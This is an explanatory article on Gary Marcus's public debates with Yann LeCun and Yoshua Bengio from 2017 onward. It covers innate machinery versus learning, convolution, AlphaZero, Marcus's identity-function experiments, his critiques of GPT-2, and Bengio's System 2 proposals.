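# Gary Marcus's debates with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio

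## The 2017 New York debate: how much should be built into an AI system?

Since 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued in public with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, about what a learning machine needs besides data. Marcus first debated LeCun at New York University (NYU) on October 5, 2017. They discussed how much innate machinery AI needs, meaning the algorithms, forms of representation or knowledge a system has before it learns from experience. Marcus argued that AI needed much more of it, while LeCun thought AI could rely mostly on general learning mechanisms.

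Marcus came to AI from developmental psychology. Much of his research, according to the interviewer Martin Ford, has dealt with how children learn language. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber acquired. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes computational building blocks that he thinks a mind needs. LeCun is best known for convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images that he developed in the late 1980s in Toronto and at Bell Labs. In 2017 he held posts at NYU and at Facebook's AI laboratory. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, did not take part in the New York event but debated Marcus two years later. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) recounts how LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton set out to revive interest in neural networks, which they rebranded as "deep learning". The three shared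 the 2018 Turing Award.

### Learning, symbols and the nature–nurture dispute

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Given the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, it may return a score for each animal the photograph might show. It does this through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer, uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error (a procedure called backpropagation), and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers, though Marcus and his opponents later disagreed about how broadly the term applies. Engineers used to design a classifier's input features by hand, and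 only the classifier was trained. In deep learning, every stage from raw pixels to answer is trained, as LeCun stressed in a lecture on November 20, 2017 that Kiran Vodrahalli (2017) wrote up in *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*.

Symbol manipulation computes by explicit rules over variables and structured expressions, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In the rule "add *-ed* to the stem", the stem is a variable, so the rule works for any regular verb, including a newly coined one. Marcus's Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* describes the approach as treating thinking "as if it were a kind of algebra". Marcus has spent much of his career arguing for hybrid systems, which combine symbol manipulation with neural networks instead of replacing them.

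The question of how much to build into an AI system resembles an older one about how much of the human mind is inborn. Nativists hold that much of it is. Noam Chomsky, for example, argued that children could not pick up language as they do without a dedicated "language acquisition device". Empiricists, from John Locke onward, hold that general learning from the senses supplies nearly everything. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the paper that grew out of the debate, Marcus uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning. He points out that virtually everyone now accepts that genes and experience work together, and that nativists count inborn learning mechanisms as innate too. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that, as a student, he stumbled on the transcript of a debate about the same question between Chomsky and the developmental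 psychologist Jean Piaget. Seymour Papert, one of Piaget's allies, spoke there about the perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s, and his remarks drew LeCun into the field.

### Marcus's list of ten

The philosopher David Chalmers moderated the New York debate, which the center he directs with Ned Block had organized. The announcement, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, described critics of deep learning such as Marcus as asking for more "innate domain-specific machinery", that is, equipment for particular subjects such as language or physics. What Marcus proposed on the night was broader. His ten candidates, most of which concern how a system represents things, were:

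- Representations of objects.
- Structured, algebraic representations, in which the same parts can fill different roles. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share their words and differ in who did what.
- Operations over variables. Someone who hears "ga ti ga" and "li na li" can tell that "wo fe wo" follows the same pattern, because the rule (first syllable, another syllable, first syllable again) applies to sounds never heard before.
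- A distinction between types and tokens, or kinds and individuals.
- The capacity to represent sets, places, routes, trajectories, obstacles, and individuals that persist over time.
- A way to represent the affordances of objects, meaning what an agent can do with them. A chair affords sitting, and so does a sturdy crate.
- Spatiotemporal contiguity, roughly the expectation that things move along unbroken paths.
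- Causality.
- Translational invariance, which lets a system recognize a pattern wherever it turns up.
- Weighing costs against benefits.

The journalist Matthew Hutson illustrates the distinction between types and tokens with "dog versus my dog", in an article excerpted in *A.I. needs to learn like a human child* (Bownds, 2018). A system that has only the type can label every dog in a picture and still fail to recognize one as a particular dog it has seen before.

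Marcus drew the list from the computational primitives of *The Algebraic Mind* and from the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, number, space and other agents. Several entries, such as variables and the type-token distinction, are not specific to any domain. He later called the omission of time glaring and thought he should perhaps have added the ability to infer other people's intentions.

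Marcus's evidence came largely from biology. Newborns distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds, late-term fetuses respond differently to upright and inverted face patterns, and newborn chicks distinguish biological motion from other motion. These findings make a good case that animals have a lot of innate structure. They apply less directly to machines, which need not become intelligent the way animals did, and Marcus calls it an open empirical question whether artificial general intelligence requires such structure.

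The paper of January 2018 also gave the dispute a notation:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. The function *f* has no stated form and nobody can put numbers into it, so the formula works as a checklist. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, *a* would be some minimal operation, such as adjusting weights after reward, and the rest would come from *e*.

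No working system can go that far. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning algorithm is best across all possible problems, so any algorithm that generalizes well on some of them must favor certain patterns over others. That keeps *a* above zero. Marcus cites a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the parallel claim about *r*. LeCun accepts this mathematics, and in his conversation with Manyika he uses the same theorems to argue that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be completely general. The two men therefore disagree about how far above the minimum a designer should go and whether the additions should look like Marcus's ten.

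### LeCun's answer

When Chalmers pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate in an AI system. The written account of this exchange comes from Marcus. He adds that LeCun proposed no other candidates, and concludes that LeCun wants *a*, *r* and *k* all to approach zero.

LeCun's talks over the following months support most of that account. On February 2, 2018, he discussed innate priors (assumptions that designers put in before training) at Stanford with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. Abigail See (2018), who moderated, reports that LeCun repeatedly spoke against such priors and argued that a system should learn all its structure from the environment. Manning called structure a "necessary good", while LeCun called it a "necessary evil", arguing that every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete.

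According to the same summary, though, LeCun granted that structure is necessary at present. He also agreed with Manning that reward should ideally be innate, so that a system treats understanding the world correctly as its own reward instead of waiting for a task-specific score. Both points fit poorly with a blank slate. An inborn drive to predict is innate machinery, and it is missing from Marcus's list of ten. LeCun also doesn't seem to want *a* to be weak. In the November lecture he wondered whether the brain's learning algorithm rests on a single principle, like the aerodynamics that birds and airplanes share. A compact algorithm can still be powerful, and Marcus's "approach zero" doesn't distinguish compact from weak.

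According to Vodrahalli's notes of the November lecture, LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks, such as the hidden half of a face or the next moment of a scene. He argued that a machine could acquire this ability by watching the world, predicting what it cannot yet see, and checking each prediction against what happens. This would give it more information to learn from than other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives only an occasional signal of success or failure, so it needs enormous numbers of trials, which is tolerable in a game but dangerous in a car. Human labels carry more information, but animals learn without them. Predicting video supplies a detailed correction at every moment. LeCun later told Manyika he hoped that a system trained this way would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move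 independently, both of which closely resemble items on Marcus's list.

LeCun also cites infants, who he says learn between about six and ten months that unsupported objects fall, partly by throwing toys off their high chairs. The timing alone doesn't show that they learn this, since an ability can also appear late because the brain has matured. Marcus gives the example of sexual behavior, which develops years after birth but is still partly under genetic control.

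In 2017 the program was mostly a hope. According to the lecture notes, networks trained to predict pixels gave blurry frames because they averaged several possible futures. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better test. The team, which included LeCun, trained a model called V-JEPA to fill in masked parts of ordinary videos, without building in a concept of an object. The model predicts an abstract summary of the missing part, which it learns for itself, rather than the pixels. The researchers then borrowed a method from infant psychology. They showed the model pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible (such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen lifts), and measured which clip produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA picked out the impossible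 clip 98% of the time on one benchmark, IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. Versions that saw only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70%.

This supports LeCun on the first item of the list and on part of the fifth, since the model was tracking individuals that persist out of sight. The support is less consistent elsewhere. V-JEPA averaged 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, and Marcus helped design the one with the lower score. It did little better than chance on violations involving interactions between objects, such as collisions or one solid object passing through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be too rare in the training videos, that the model's memory of three or four seconds may be too short, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also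 doubts that watching is enough. None of these tests covers variables or the type-token distinction, where Marcus's argument has always been strongest.

### Convolution as a test case

LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, itself has built-in structure. A small grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. A layer that connects every pixel to each of 784 units needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, not counting any constant each unit adds. A convolutional layer can instead use one 3 by 3 filter, which has nine weights. The filter slides over the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the nine pixels underneath by the nine weights and adds up the products. If each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is large wherever a dark area meets a brighter one to its right, so the same nine weights can detect that edge anywhere in the image. In the fully connected layer,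 each unit has its own weights, so when one unit learns to detect an edge in one corner, that doesn't help other units detect it elsewhere.

Real convolutional networks use many filters and many layers, but they are built on the same assumption, that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. This is translational invariance, the ninth item on Marcus's list. Strictly, the filter's response moves with the pattern, and later layers that pool neighboring responses make the final output insensitive to position. LeCun built the assumption in by hand. He told Mitchell he replicated the filters across the image because images are "shift invariant".

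In a 1989 paper that Marcus quotes, LeCun explained why it helped. He wrote that good performance on new examples of real-world problems requires building in "some a priori knowledge about the task", and concluded that generalization improves "as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". LeCun's answer to Chalmers 28 years later looks like a reversal of this view, and Marcus presents it as one.

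However, LeCun's circumstances had changed since Bell Labs, where he had roughly 5,000 training images of handwritten digits. A network with hundreds of thousands of free weights can fit that many examples in countless ways, most of which fail on new digits, and the shared filter rules out nearly all of them. By 2017 he was thinking about systems that learn from unlimited unlabeled video. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which all but nine of each unit's weights are zero and every unit has the same nine, so training could in principle arrive at it without help. LeCun made this argument at Stanford, where, See reports, he said that a similar network without the constraint would work just as well but take longer to train. He argued that the brain has no convolutional wiring and learns edge detectors anyway, and he guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten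 years.

The two statements are compatible if the first is read as advice for a designer with little data and the second as a claim about what learning can do with plenty. But LeCun gave no measurement of how much longer learning takes without the prior. If it takes more data or computing power than anyone has, the prior is necessary in practice. The forecast about obsolescence has held up reasonably well. V-JEPA uses a transformer, a more general architecture than a convolutional network, although a transformer for images still applies the same weights to every patch of the picture.

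A nine-weight filter counts as innate by Marcus's definition, since the network has it before any learning. But his definition is broad. He also lists the number of layers, the learning rate and the choice of activation function as innate assumptions. By that standard, every neural network is full of innate machinery, and the title question of the debate is almost trivial. Convolution refutes the idea of a literal blank slate, which LeCun did not defend. It gives much weaker support to the other nine candidates, because sharing weights across an image is very different from supplying a notion of cause or a format for variables.

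### AlphaZero, and whether evolution is a kind of learning

The best evidence for LeCun's side seemed to arrive within weeks of the debate, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go to a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no record of human games, and DeepMind's paper described it as "starting *tabula rasa*". Its successor AlphaZero added chess and the Japanese game shogi in December 2017. The argument that Marcus made in reply takes up most of his paper. (The same month he published "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", a separate and more general attack.)

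Marcus listed what DeepMind's programmers had built into the system. They gave it the rules of the game, the layout of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores sequences of moves and countermoves and keeps statistics on how each branch turns out. They arranged the convolutional layers to suit the board, and for Go they added a routine that exploited the game's symmetry under rotation and reflection. The chess version left that routine out because chess lacks this symmetry. People who knew the games made these choices, and the system learned none of them. Marcus therefore described the program as a hybrid that embedded deep learning in a classical symbolic search, which made it closer to what he had been recommending than to a blank slate.

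For contrast, he pointed to DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which received the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, but had no rules or tree search. Marcus guessed that DeepMind had tried this simpler system on Go, failed and kept quiet about it. He considered it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He was less sure that adding the right knowledge helps across many kinds of problem, because nobody had searched systematically for what to add.

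Some evidence supported the broader claim. Hutson's article, as Bownds excerpts it, describes a program from the company Vicarious with a built-in assumption that the world contains interacting objects. When researchers moved the bricks or added balls in the Atari game Breakout, the program kept playing well without further training, while a standard neural network "flailed". Breakout suits that assumption unusually well, because it consists of a paddle, a ball and neatly arranged bricks.

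Later work at DeepMind reduced what programmers had to supply. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite MuZero, a 2020 system that learned its own internal simulation of Go and of video games, so it could look ahead without a programmed copy of the rules. Marcus had expected that a single system for both board games and Atari would need a broader set of innate machinery than either of the earlier systems. MuZero handled both with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had. Learning therefore replaced one of the two large items in Marcus's inventory, the programmed copy of the rules, but MuZero kept the other, tree search, which he cared about most.

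One reply to Marcus is that evolution is just learning on a longer time scale, so whatever is innate in an animal was ultimately learned, and all such inventories are beside the point. Marcus does not say who put this to him, but he calls it one of the weakest rejoinders he has heard. He answers that if "learning" covers any change over time, it covers Plato's position as well as Locke's, and rock formations have learned their shape. Evolution is a way of producing creatures with prior knowledge, so it cannot be an alternative to prior knowledge.

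This is right about individuals, since a newborn ibex can keep its footing on a cliff before it has any experience, whatever its ancestors went through. The reply is still relevant to engineering, because it suggests that a search process could fill in *a*, *r* and *k* in place of a human designer. Dupoux and colleagues propose such a process. In their scheme, an inner loop is one agent's lifetime, during which it learns by observing and acting. An outer loop adjusts the agent's "genetic code", a set of parameters that fixes its starting state, according to how well whole lifetimes turn out. They write that no animal begins as a *tabula rasa*, and they give each agent a controller that decides when to explore, plan or act and stays hard-wired throughout its life. LeCun, a co-author, thus accepts a substantial innate component, provided that an optimization process and not a programmer writes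 it. The drawback is that the outer loop would need millions of complete lifetimes, since each counts as a single data point.

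## The quarrel with LeCun over the limits of deep learning, 2018 and 2019

Marcus and LeCun were on friendly terms when they debated in New York. That ended, as Marcus tells it in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, on January 2, 2018, when he published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Marcus granted in the paper that deep learning had brought large advances in speech recognition, image recognition and game playing. He thought it worked best at sorting inputs into a limited set of categories, when there was plenty of data and new cases resembled old ones. For general intelligence, he argued, researchers would have to add other techniques. He had ten concerns about deep learning as it then stood:

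- It needs very large amounts of data.
- What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly to new conditions.
- It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses.
- It struggles with open-ended inference.
- People cannot easily see why a network gives a particular answer.
- Researchers have not integrated it well with prior knowledge.
- It does not inherently distinguish causes from correlations.
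- It presumes a largely stable world.
- Its answers are often good approximations, but users cannot fully trust them.
- Engineers find it hard to build dependable systems with it.

Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately work out whether a friend has a schmister. The networks of 2018 could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus thought people could learn from a definition because they store it as a rule over variables. He also cited his 1999 experiment in which seven-month-olds picked up syllable patterns like "ga ti ga" in two minutes. Other researchers have asked how much the speech the infants had already heard helped them, though Marcus points to later work suggesting that newborns can do something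 similar.

His main example of poor transfer was DeepMind's Atari system. According to a widely circulated video, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes of training on Breakout that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Marcus replied that it had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had only learned what to do in very particular situations. A more efficient successor failed the Vicarious tests on Breakout, where even a change in the paddle's height hurt its performance. Marcus saw the same weakness in language systems. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that 16 reading systems had to answer questions about, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

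Open-ended inference means drawing conclusions that a text does not state. A reader who misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" will draw the wrong conclusions about who might be left. According to Marcus, reading systems did fairly well when the passage stated the answer, and much worse when they had to combine several sentences or bring in background knowledge. One of his examples was whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. He knew of nobody who had tried to use deep learning on such questions.

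### The identity function

Marcus thought many of these problems had the same source, which he had found in experiments on small networks in 1997. He trained them on the identity function, f(x) = x, using numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit. The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not been trained on, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), a network would return 14 (1110).

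A network with four inputs and four outputs, and no layers in between, is enough to show why. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>i2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>i3</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + w<sub>i4</sub>x<sub>4</sub>

After each example, training changes every weight in proportion to the error at its output and the value of its input. If t<sub>i</sub> is the correct digit and η is a small number that sets the size of the step, the change is:

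Δw<sub>ij</sub> = −η (y<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>) x<sub>j</sub>

For every even number, x<sub>4</sub> is 0, so the change to each weight from the last input is also 0, however large the error, and these weights keep their random starting values. The correct last digit is always 0, so training pushes the other three weights into the last output toward 0. Suppose w<sub>44</sub> started at 0.05. When the network receives 1111, its last output is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.05, which rounds to 0. For the network to copy the digit, w<sub>44</sub> would have to be about 1.

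Adding layers doesn't help, because the change to any weight leaving an input is still multiplied by that input's value. Marcus tried more hidden units and more hidden layers and got the same result. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) adds that the usual techniques for improving generalization, such as penalizing large weights, don't fix the problem either.

The result applies to fully connected networks that represent each digit separately, not to all neural networks. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained two small networks on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the 16 odd numbers up to 31. Over 100 runs, the fully connected network averaged 12% on the odd numbers, presumably because of lucky starting weights. A convolutional network scored 100%, because it shares weights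 across digits, so what it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus had already written in 2018 that convolution solves one class of problems like his but is not a general solution.

Mitchell and colleagues found other ways around the problem. One was to swap the codes, so the network receives a 1 for the digit 0 and a 0 for the digit 1. The last input is then always active during training, so its weights do change. They call this a "cheap hack", since it would fail if the training data had more than one fixed digit. Another was to convert the binary string into a single number and fit a straight line, which works for numbers of any size but avoids the difficulty rather than solving it.

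Mitchell and Bowers also built a network with shared weights that distinguished "ga ti ga" from "ga ti ti" patterns in syllables it had not been trained on. Marcus had used this kind of task to argue for operations over variables, so the result counts against his view that only symbol manipulation can do it reliably. But the researchers had to analyze each task, decide what should stay the same when its parts moved or changed, and build that into the network, which makes it innate machinery in Marcus's sense. People may rely on something similar. Mitchell and Bowers suggest that the copying task is easy for us because we see at once which input position goes with which output position. If someone replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols and shuffled the outputs, we too would find it much harder.

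Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also share weights across positions, so they can avoid this failure. They can still have gaps where the training data never varied. A larger and more varied training set leaves fewer gaps but doesn't change the rule that produces them.

### "Mostly wrong" and "exactly zero"

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, replied to Marcus's paper on Twitter on January 4. His first tweet, quoted in The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works*, called the article disappointing and complained that Marcus barely addressed the accomplishments of deep learning. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports at least ten tweets. Dietterich argued that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. His example was a translation system, which reads a sentence,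 represents it in memory and then generates a new one, and which he said does this better than any symbolic system ever had. He described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out. This was a good answer to the view of deep learning as mainly a classifier, but it did not address the evidence about transfer.

Dietterich also disputed the distinction between interpolation (predicting between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them), on which Marcus's argument rested. According to Mitchell and colleagues, he held that no method extrapolates, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. In reply, they cite Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to predict a comet's return after some 75 years, about twice the longest orbital period Newton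 had known. Convolution partly supports both sides. It makes the last digit look like the first, as Dietterich would expect, but the network doesn't find that representation by itself.

LeCun wrote that "Tom is exactly right". He also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". Synced reported these remarks. Marcus is the source for the verdict "mostly wrong", which he repeats in several later essays. In one of them, *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* (2022), he uses it as evidence that he was first with ideas LeCun later adopted.

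The charge of confusion was only partly fair. Marcus did define deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a technique for classifying patterns, and most of his examples involved labeled data. But he also wrote in the paper that deep learning and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, were "not in logical opposition", and he discussed LeCun's plan to train networks on video. He thought the plan useful but expected the resulting systems to still need large amounts of data, lack explicit variables and make no advance in open-ended inference.

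Marcus had made four recommendations. He wanted research on hybrid systems and on learners that set their own goals, as children do. He also wanted more use of psychology and harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video. None came with a working algorithm, which may be what LeCun meant, since he later challenged Marcus to propose practical alternatives.

### The Twitter dispute of November 2018

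The quarrel resumed after Bengio told *Technology Review* that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning, causality and exploring the world. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), Marcus recalls that he agreed with almost every word and tweeted the interview, expecting only a few retweets. He added in the tweet that he had been saying much the same since 2012, which helps explain why the quarrel resumed.

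According to Marcus, LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning, had no right to criticize it because he did not develop algorithms, and had come to appreciate it only in the last few days. Marcus answered that he had used deep learning at his own company, had praised convolution in the New York debate, and had written in January that the field should not abandon the method. He defended his right to criticize it by saying that science needs critics and that LeCun himself had criticized other people's approaches. In at least one tweet, LeCun put his position more mildly, accepting that critics need not offer alternatives but saying that people get credit for a solution only if they propose one.

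On November 26, LeCun tweeted that something was obviously missing from AI and that the interesting question was what (reproduced in The Next Web, 2018). He predicted that deep learning would be part of the solution, and defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions". Backpropagation calculates the gradient. This definition covers any system that learns by following gradients, provided its output is more than a weighted sum of its inputs. It doesn't matter how the system's parts are connected, whether anyone labeled the data, or whether the task is classification.

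This puts much of Marcus's criticism out of range. The failure of a fully connected network on odd numbers is a fact about one design, and a convolutional network is equally an example of deep learning. The need for labels is a fact about one kind of training. Even the lack of variables need not count against deep learning, because researchers can build something like variables into a network and still train it with gradients. Marcus's paper mentions the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory, as a tentative step toward hybrids. LeCun could call the same system deep learning. (Bengio offered a broad definition of his own in Montreal the next year.)

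The definition also makes LeCun's claim much easier to accept. Marcus had always said that deep learning would be part of the answer, so the two no longer disagreed about that. They still disagreed about whether the rest of the system would need explicit rules and variables, and whether gradients could produce them or a programmer had to put them in. AlphaZero's hand-written tree search, for example, falls outside even LeCun's definition. Marcus similarly argued in his essay that what matters is how a system works and whether parts of it manipulate symbols, whatever the whole is called.

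They agreed about many of the weaknesses too. In *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*, a Wired article excerpted by pbokelly (2018), LeCun accepted that deep learning needed too much data, could not reason and lacked common sense, and said he had been saying so for four years. He still expected deep learning, "properly crafted", to provide the answer. BigML's *Deep Learning Part 1 Not as Deep as You Think* (2019), a post on a machine learning company's blog, described the two men as talking past each other. It argued that Marcus was right about the failures but wrong to present them as news. All of machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and textbooks had said so for decades. The complaint about novelty is fair, but the limit is no less serious for anyone who hopes to reach general intelligence this way, since people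 cope with unfamiliar cases all the time.

### Marcus's tests of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, first to predict the next word or word fragment. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. GPT-2 was therefore a test of what Marcus had predicted in 2018 about deep learning without labels. He also treated it as a test of the empiricist view from the New York debate, because it had 1.5 billion adjustable weights, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and had almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world.

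Marcus began posting GPT-2's mistakes on Twitter in the fall of 2019 and collected many of them in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. He praised the model's fluency and its ability to stay on topic. It correctly continued a sentence about growing up in Athens by saying that the speaker was fluent in Greek, but it gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. When someone put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 made the total five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. The same prompt about a man from Delphi produced Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic on different runs. GPT-2 got about 20.6% right on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

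In most of these cases the model chose the right kind of word (a number or a language) but the wrong word. Marcus concluded that it was predicting text without keeping track of what the text described. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he gives the example of a person who has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Marcus argued that to answer reliably, a system needs a world model, which he usually calls a cognitive model. This is an internal representation of how things are and how they change. A video game, for example, stores where each character is and what it is carrying, and updates that record after every move. Marcus thought GPT-2 had no comparably stable representation.

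According to Marcus, LeCun gave two replies. In one, LeCun said the mistakes were peculiar to numbers, on which nobody had specifically trained GPT-2. Its errors about places, languages and clothes are good evidence against that. In the other, which Marcus recalled in 2022, LeCun said Marcus was fighting a "rear-guard battle", the kind a retreating army fights to cover its withdrawal. Marcus's later essay *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* gives the phrase as "rearguard action". This second reply predicted that Marcus's side would lose, but did not explain why GPT-2 failed.

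### Later models and the diagnosis

Many of the failures soon disappeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave Marcus's old prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks them. Its correct answers included the totals of three trophies and four cookies. Alexander also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. It now correctly answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. He tested similar questions to check that OpenAI had not simply patched Marcus's examples.

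The test was small and only Alexander marked it, but it also showed a weakness in the original method. GPT-2 and GPT-3 continue text, and the most likely continuation is not always the logical answer. Someone from Trenton, New Jersey, who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable guess. When Alexander asked GPT-3 directly what a Trenton native's first language was, it answered English.

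By late 2026, models could do much harder work than these puzzles, so the 2019 failures are obsolete as evidence about the best current systems. The evaluation organization METR reported in November that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR did not repeat Marcus's prompts, but an agent that lost track of objects and quantities the way GPT-2 did could hardly finish such work.

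Alexander questioned Marcus's explanation for these errors. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but saw no reason to think it had acquired cognitive models. He offered to bet that he could break GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. He objected that Marcus had not named any kind of reasoning problem that such models could never solve, and that steady improvement was poor evidence of a dead end. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If errors like these prove that a system has no world model, the child may not have one either. Alexander suspected that world models develop gradually from simpler pattern recognition, though he put the odds at close to even.

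Pinker, who taught Marcus at MIT, took the other side. He doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders, and argued that even success would not show that human language works like GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence. His doubt about larger models has held up poorly, but his argument about what success would show is harder to dismiss, since two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

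Marcus claimed that reliable reasoning requires a world model, and that scaling, which means adding size, data and computing power without changing the basic design, would not produce one. He wrote in 2020 that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger bodies of text was "like waiting for a miracle". If today's models have learned world models in training, the first claim may be right, but the second is doubtful. If they succeed without world models, the first claim is wrong, at least for the tasks they can do. A third possibility, more favorable to Marcus, is that some of the progress came from changes other than scale. Developers have made such changes since GPT-2, and current agents can write and run ordinary programs, which is symbol manipulation. Test scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require evidence about what the networks represent internally,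 and comparisons of the same model with and without its added tools.

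## The Montreal debate with Bengio, December 2019, and its aftermath

Marcus debated Bengio on the evening of December 23, 2019, while he was still posting GPT-2's mistakes on Twitter. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderated the debate at Mila, where Bengio was scientific director. The organizers scheduled two hours for the event, according to their page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Each man gave a brief presentation, then they talked with each other and took audience questions, according to Smith (2020) in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*. Pressenza's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI* had announced that both thought the field might benefit from hearing where they agreed and disagreed. DeepLearning.AI's *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* described the conversation as "remarkably civil".

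A year later, Marcus said the question had been whether big data and deep learning alone were enough to reach artificial general intelligence (quoted in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade*, 2020). This makes the two sound further apart than they were, because Bengio didn't think more data would be enough either. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), he and Anirudh Goyal wrote that larger datasets and more computing power were "important but insufficient". They thought deep learning needed more inductive biases, which are assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions over others.

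Both men also thought that current systems generalized poorly beyond their training distribution, the range of cases their training data came from. They argued mainly about how to fix this. Goyal and Bengio were particularly interested in combinations of familiar concepts that training data would never contain, however much of it there was. For example, a reader can follow a science fiction story about something that has never happened, because the parts are familiar. Goyal and Bengio cite Marcus's 1998 paper, which included his experiments on the identity function, among the earlier work on this problem.

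### System 1 and System 2

Twelve days before the debate, Bengio had given a talk called "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning" at the NeurIPS conference. The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, intuitive and hard to put into words. System 2 is slow and deliberate, proceeds step by step, and can usually be put into words. Goyal and Bengio give the example of driving home. A driver can chat with a passenger on a familiar route, but has to concentrate when construction blocks the road and may ask the passenger to be quiet.

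The two kinds of thinking also work together. Someone learning a foreign language applies grammar rules slowly and consciously at first, and with practice may forget the rules and simply speak. Planning relies on intuition to suggest a few options worth considering. Bengio thought deep learning had mostly achieved System 1 abilities, and he wanted neural networks to have System 2 abilities as well.

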